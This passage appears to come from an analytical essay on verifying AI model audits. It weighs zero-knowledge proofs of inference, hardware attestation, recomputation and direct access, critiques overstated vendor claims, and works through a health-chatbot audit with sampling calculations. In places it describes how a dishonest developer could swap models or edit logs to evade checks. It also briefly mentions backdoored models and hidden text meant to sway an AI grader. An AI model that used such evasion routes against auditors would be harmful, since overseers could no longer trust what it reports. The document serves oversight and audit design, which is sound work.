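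Before Attestable launched, Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv* reported that people in the industry expected the startup's technology to verify "the authenticity of data". A proof can show only that the data has not changed since someone committed to it.

### Hardware attestation described as proof

Phrases such as "cryptographic proof" are defensible for hardware attestation because the chip signs its report with a secret key. But they mislead someone who has read about zkSNARKs, since anyone who steals the key can forge an attestation.

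The phrase "cryptographic receipt" in the article about Lucid Computing is better, since a receipt's value depends on who issued it. Nexithon Technologies observes that a contract can promise to keep a customer's work in the European Union but can't show which chip did the work. Attestation helps because its signature identifies the chip, but someone still has to establish where that chip is.

Tinfoil's founders promise that customers can use AI without having to trust Tinfoil "or any cloud provider" with private data. This is plausible for Tinfoil if customers check which software is running, but harder to defend for cloud providers. They have physical access to their servers, which attacks such as Battering RAM require.

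The talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* presents "cryptographic proof of the AI model pipeline" for a system called MindEye 2. The speaker puts the compute overhead at only 10%. FlashProve's overhead is far higher, so 10% suggests signed records or attestation rather than a proof of every calculation. An auditor who hears "cryptographic proof" should ask what would happen if the machine's owner were dishonest.

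### Attestable's launch claims

Attestable announced its $20 million funding on August 11, 2026. Its launch post, quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, describes practical zero-knowledge proofs as an obstacle that "was considered impossible" and adds, "We solved it."

Whether this is true depends on what "practical" means. Lagrange had announced a proof for Google's Gemma 3 almost a year earlier, so proofs for language models were already possible. Attestable's figures are impressive if they are correct. For Gemma 4 31B, the company reports proving a 16,000-token text at 53 tokens a second on a single H100, which works out at about five minutes. It also reports proofs of at most 7.92 mebibytes and checking times below 0.65 seconds, a small fraction of FlashProve's.

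The 16,000-token limit is one sixteenth of Gemma 4's normal limit. noze also found that Attestable describes its arithmetic inconsistently. The company writes that it converts all matrix multiplications to whole numbers, but elsewhere that it uses floating-point arithmetic for "almost all of the operations". Most of the individual calculations are part of matrix multiplications, so the second description can be right only if it counts kinds of operation rather than individual calculations.

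A bigger problem is that nobody outside Attestable could test its security claims. As of August 12, the company had not named its proof system, published a soundness analysis or released anything that would let others repeat its benchmarks. It claimed 100 bits of security, but outsiders could not tell whether that number was proved or relied on a conjecture. Such work does not require secrecy, since Anthropic published FlashProve's code, protocol and Lean proofs less than three months later.

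Bar-On's statements in the CTech interview go furthest beyond the proofs. "We mathematically prove what everyone does," he said, adding that the parties don't have to trust each other. But a company can prove only the computations it chooses to prove. An employee can copy a file, or a second data center can train another model, without affecting any of the proofs.

He also said that AI labs would be able to "prove to a third party that they maintain security". Proofs could help with part of this. If a lab checked a proof for each reply before sending it, an intruder would find it harder to smuggle out weights disguised as replies. But later proofs would still be valid even if the intruder had carried the weights out on a drive.

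The claim about only doing good followed a remark that AI could cure cancer or do "very bad things", and reads more like a hope for the technology than a product description. In its own summary, CTech writes that customers can verify which calculations an AI system performs and what information it uses. This is close to what proofs support.

### Training limits and approved models

Razzaq says regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that hardware is serving a model and to enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models.

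Proofs alone don't show that a provider is following a rule to serve only approved models, because it could serve an unapproved model on the same chips and attach no proof to its replies. For the rule to work, the regulator would have to publish the commitments of approved models, treat a missing proof as a violation, and have some way to detect replies that nobody reported. Constantin likewise writes that regulators could check that a provider's chips were serving approved models, but doesn't mention these conditions.

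Anthropic makes a more cautious claim about limits on the pace of AI development, writing that proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking compliance. This wording allows for the other tools that inspectors would need, such as chip inventories and power meters, but doesn't name them.

The Manifund project's first goal is to prove bounds on the compute used for pretraining, "without requiring too much hardware R&D". Cryptography could supply much of that proof for a declared run, so the goal is reasonable as long as nobody reads a bound on one run as a bound on the developer's total compute.

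*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a draft policy design in which developers commit to their training data and intermediate weights with a governing body. These commitments are one part of a wider system, and the design explicitly depends on other evidence too. "Low trust" is also more accurate than "trustless", since it leaves open who still has to trust whom. The author asks experts in policy, cybersecurity and engineering to point out errors in the draft.

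### Does anyone informed expect more?

Defenders of the technology can reply that proofs remove a class of easy deception. Kind writes that the guarantees "might seem trivial on the surface" but address real problems. According to Kind, Anthropic has silently modified the inputs to its models, and OpenAI regularly swaps models without telling users.

This reply is largely right, and ordinary records don't solve the problem. noze points out that Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, does not log requests by default, and that even a complete log would not show which weights produced each answer.

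But the benefit depends on which relation is proved and on whether anyone uses the proofs. A proof exposes a modified input only if the provider has to reveal or commit to the whole input, including any hidden instructions. Сизов reports that no lab plans to deploy FlashProve, so swapping models remains easy for now.

Defenders can also argue that no informed person expects a proof to show more than a correct computation. Some of the field's writing supports them. EZKL gives "I ran this publicly available neural network on some private data", together with the output, as an example of what its users can prove. That wording implies nothing about where the data came from. South and colleagues claim only that a model with fixed weights reached a stated score on public inputs. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants discussed proving whether a running model is the one that outsiders evaluated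 or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

Anthropic calls its FlashProve post "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", but one claim in the post's summary is slightly too strong. The summary describes the problem as checking that a reply came from the model a developer claims to be using, and says that proofs "solve this problem". The rest of that sentence is accurate because it refers only to a model that the provider has committed to. Someone still has to connect that commitment to the model's name.

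The other examples count against the defenders. Informed people made most of the inflated claims. Bar-On is a mathematician, Cho is a blockchain specialist, and *Attestable Audits* describes its method accurately elsewhere. The people making these claims probably know that they go further than the proofs, but their readers may not. Chainscore Labs addresses compliance officers, Polyhedra writes about hospitals, and Attestable hopes that governments will rely on its technology. A regulator who accepts a "compliance certificate" at face value may not ask who checked the model for bias.

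A few examples can't show how common such claims are. But specialists have also overestimated proofs in their formal work, where marketing doesn't explain the error. Luck and colleagues judged six audit schemes at least partly vulnerable. Their designers understood the cryptography but left out the condition that would have connected a good audit score to good performance in use.

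## How should a safety audit use proofs?

A safety audit should use proofs to show that the model people use is the one that evaluators tested, but it needs other evidence to show that the model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report in which a developer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Proofs can support some steps of that argument, such as the claim that certain replies came from the tested model.

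### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot that tells callers to a health service how soon they should see a doctor. A regulator will approve the chatbot only if it underestimates the urgency of at most 6% of cases. The developer won't reveal the weights, so the regulator asks an outside evaluator to test the model and wants proofs of the results.

| Step | Claim | Proof | Main assumption | Outside evidence |
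|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The developer has fixed its model | None beyond the commitment | Nobody can open the commitment to other weights | A public register that shows everyone the same dated commitment |
| Test | The committed model gave these 10,000 answers | A proof of inference for each answer | The proof system is sound and the verifier's code is correct | Doctors' judgments, and questions drawn from real calls after the commitment |
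| Approve | The regulator accepts this commitment | None beyond the regulator's signature | Only the regulator has its signing key | The evaluator's report |
| Serve | The approved model wrote the replies | Proofs of inference for a random sample | The developer fixed the replies before the draw | Receipts for what callers received |

The developer should commit to the version of the model it will serve and to everything else that shapes a reply, including the hidden instructions, any filter and the rule for choosing tokens.

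In the test, the proofs stop the developer from having a better model or a team of doctors answer the evaluator's questions. One GPU can prove all 10,000 answers in about 26 hours at FlashProve's speed. Doctors then read the answers and find that 380 (3.8%) underestimate the urgency. By the earlier sampling bound, a model with a true error rate above 5.8% would have at most an e⁻⁸ chance, or about 0.0003, of doing this well. The model therefore meets the 6% limit, provided that the doctors judged correctly and future calls resemble the ones in the test.

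The regulator signs the commitments along with the permitted use and an expiry date. If the evaluator tested only calls from adults, the approval should exclude children. If the developer retrains the model, even slightly, the retrained model needs a new commitment and a new test.

### How many replies to check

Suppose the service gives a million replies a day. Proving all of them would keep about 108 GPUs busy, so the auditor asks for proofs of 300 replies chosen at random.

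If 1% of the replies came from a cheaper substitute model, each challenge has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 challenges catch at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The same 300 challenges would work about as well for a billion replies, because the result depends on the share of substituted replies and hardly at all on the total. Smaller shares require more challenges:

| Share of replies substituted | Challenges for a 95% chance of catching one | Proving time on one GPU |
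|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | About 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 8 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 3 days |

The auditor has less work to do. The 300 proofs take up about 5.6 gigabytes, and checking them one after another on 24 processor threads would take 85 minutes. But in Pogorelec's measurements, one thread checks a proof almost as fast as 24 do, so the auditor could check 24 proofs at once and finish in about five minutes, if the computer has enough memory.

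If all 300 proofs are valid, the auditor can say that a developer who substituted 1% of the replies would have had about a 95% chance of failing. The chance that the developer is honest also depends on how likely the developer was to cheat in the first place, so it may not be 95%.

The auditor must also decide what counts as a failure. A GPU may crash while making a proof, but the developer can try again, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same reply each time. If the developer still can't produce a proof by an agreed deadline, the auditor should treat the reply as substituted.

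### Fix the replies before the draw

The developer must commit to its replies before it knows which ones the auditor will challenge. Suppose the developer substituted a cheaper model for the approved one, that model told a caller to wait a week, and the auditor then picks that call. If the developer can still edit its records, it can run the approved model on the same question, get "see a doctor today", record that as the reply, and produce a valid proof. It could cover up every substitution by running the approved model only 300 times a day.

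To prevent this, the developer publishes a single hash each night that fixes the whole day's log. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. If the developer later changed any reply, the log would no longer match the published hash. A beacon value released after the hash determines which 300 entries are chosen. Each entry also needs its own random number, so that nobody can guess a caller's question and check the guess against the entry's hash.

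The hash doesn't show that the log matches what callers were told. The developer could run the approved model on every question overnight and log those replies instead of the ones callers received. This wouldn't save the developer money, but a developer that wanted to give different advice might accept the cost.

Callers can catch falsified or missing replies in the log if they get a signed receipt with each reply. For a log of a million entries, a caller needs only about 20 hashes to check that the log includes her reply. If a random 1% of callers check, and the developer has falsified or left out 500 replies, the chance that at least one caller notices is about 99%. The signature prevents the developer from denying what it told the caller. Keeping a secure and complete log is a separate research problem, which Anjay Friedman of RAND discussed at the *AViD Workshop 2026*.

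### Rare and targeted substitution

Random sampling is weak against a developer that substitutes only a few replies. Suppose the developer gives false advice to 20 callers a day out of a million. The day's 300 challenges have only a 0.6% chance of catching it. If the developer did this every day for a year, the chance of catching it at least once would rise to about 89%.

To have a 95% chance of catching those 20 replies on the same day, the auditor would have to challenge about 139,000 replies, enough to keep 15 GPUs busy. Choosing the challenges more carefully is usually better. The auditor could check a larger share of calls about chest pain, where bad advice does the most harm. Any caller could also demand a proof of her own reply, so a caller who suspects that the developer has targeted her wouldn't have to depend on the auditor happening to pick her call.

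None of these checks would catch a backdoor in the approved model, because the model's replies would all be genuine.

### Proofs, attestation, recomputation and access

An auditor who wants to know which model is running has several alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs:

| Method | Cost | Secrecy | Trust | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 72 times the GPU time of serving, for FlashProve | Hides the weights | The cryptography and the verifier's code | One computation at a time, up to 1,024 tokens for FlashProve |
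| Hardware attestation | Usually low | Can hide both the weights and the test questions | The chip maker, the attested software and anyone with physical access | Programs that fit in protected memory |
| Recomputation | About the same as running the model again | Reveals the weights to whoever repeats the work | Whoever repeats the work | Any logged job that they can reproduce |
| Direct access | Mostly experts' time | Reveals the weights to evaluators | The evaluators, and the developer to show them the right model | Weights, internal behavior and new tests, but not what users receive |

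Recomputation is the better option if both sides trust the same third party with the weights. Recomputing the 300 challenged replies would take about 40 seconds of GPU time, compared with 46 minutes for proving them. Recomputation also works for conversations that exceed FlashProve's length limit. If the model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can recompute the replies, so a zero-knowledge proof is useful mainly to people without that hardware.

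Direct access is better when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. An evaluator with the weights can try new tests or look for hidden behavior, while a proof can establish only a relation that someone has already specified. Audrey Tang (2026), who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, reports in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to keep outside evaluators permanently on site. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. On-site evaluators should compute the cryptographic commitment themselves from the weights they examine, so that users can check the replies they receive against it.

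Attestation suits an auditor who trusts the chip maker and can control physical access to the servers, since someone with access may be able to forge the reports. According to the workshop summary, current versions usually can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Attestation also has to be switched on and checked. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent break-ins at companies that advertise protected hardware. At Phala, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware protection worked, but the software inside it accepted administrator commands without a password. An attacker reached that software through a second flaw and ran malicious code. An outside reviewer had flagged the missing password about three months earlier. An attestation report would have correctly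 identified the faulty software, so an auditor also has to review the code that the report identifies.

Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using when the developer won't share the weights, the two sides can't agree on a chip or a third party to trust, and a sample of short replies is enough. The health-service audit meets all three conditions, while an internal check by a company that already has the weights meets none.

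### Attestation for grant applications

Bicakci's April 2026 design for grant agencies is a case where attestation was the better choice. The agency hashes each application as it arrives, removes hidden text that might tell the model to give a high score, and hashes the cleaned version. The protected processor that scores the application adds both hashes to its signed record, along with a measurement of the software, model and rubric. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can confirm that the approved model scored the file the applicant submitted. A human panel makes the funding decision.

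Attestation is still more practical than proofs for most grant applications. Bicakci rejected proofs as too slow. FlashProve has since made them faster, but it can handle only about 750 words, and most grant applications are much longer.

To tell whether the processor ran the right software, the auditor has to compare the measurement with a reference list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, instructions and software. If the agency keeps that list, it could change the rubric to favor large universities and update the list to match, and every attestation would still pass.

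Bicakci's design makes such a change visible by having the agency sign the list when it adopts the policy and store the list in a public log. Bicakci still sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list, and would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a group of organizations keep it. Replacing attestation with proofs wouldn't remove this problem. In the health-service audit, whoever controls the register of approved commitments can approve a different model by changing one entry.

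### What evaluators and policy practitioners want

According to the workshop summary, outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models. Better tools could give them more access and let them work faster. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, described audits in which the developer doesn't share its model and the auditor doesn't share its test questions, which may be sensitive or classified.

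A proof of inference can hide the model's weights from the auditor, but it can't hide the auditor's questions from the developer, who needs them to make the proof. Attestation can protect both. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial of this kind at Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute couldn't see the weights of the Gemini model they tested, and that DeepMind couldn't see their prompts or the replies. The evaluators can therefore reuse their questions, as long as the hardware protected them. But the test ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware to keep their prompts and the replies secret from the company that operated it.

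Workshop participants also wanted methods that don't require replacing or modifying data-center hardware. This favors proofs, since FlashProve runs on an ordinary H100.

Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. Operating systems often come with hashes that identify each component, and Tang wants something similar for AI models. Each deployed version would have a hash in its name, and the developer would run it so that others could reproduce its replies exactly. Protected hardware would record the complete safety tests, including the transcripts. The developer would also place a copy of the model in escrow and commit to a schedule for revealing it, for example once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk the developer tracks. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could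 show which outputs came from the committed model.

The escrow is the most useful addition to the health-service audit. Once the model is public, anyone can repeat the tests and try new ones, so a developer that cheated would risk exposure years later. The escrowed copy would be useful even if someone broke the proof system in the meantime, provided that the hash remained secure. But escrow wouldn't help callers who had already received bad advice, and someone would have to decide when the conditions for release had been met. Complete transcripts wouldn't show whether a developer had rehearsed the tests on other hardware and recorded only the final attempt.

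### Questions for anyone offering a proof

Kind lists four things that a customer needs to know about a reply: that the provider used the right input, the right settings and the right model, and returned the output unchanged. An auditor should ask about all of these and about the evidence around the proof:

1. What is the exact relation, and which values are public?
2. Who published the commitment, when, and can everyone see that it is the same one?
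3. What evidence connects the commitment to the model named in the safety report?
4. Does the proof cover the whole input and the whole reply, including hidden instructions, filters and settings?
5. Who chose the test questions or the training data, and could the developer have seen the questions before it committed?
6. Do users get the version of the model that the proof covers, or one with different rounding?
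7. Does the system need a trusted setup, and if so, who took part?
8. Is the claimed security level proved, and who has reviewed the circuit and the verifier?
9. Can the auditor run the verifier on its own computer?
10. Who picks the replies to check, when does the developer fix them, and what happens if a proof is missing?
11. Would recomputation, attestation or direct access answer the same question at a lower cost?
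12. What could a dishonest developer do and still produce a valid proof?
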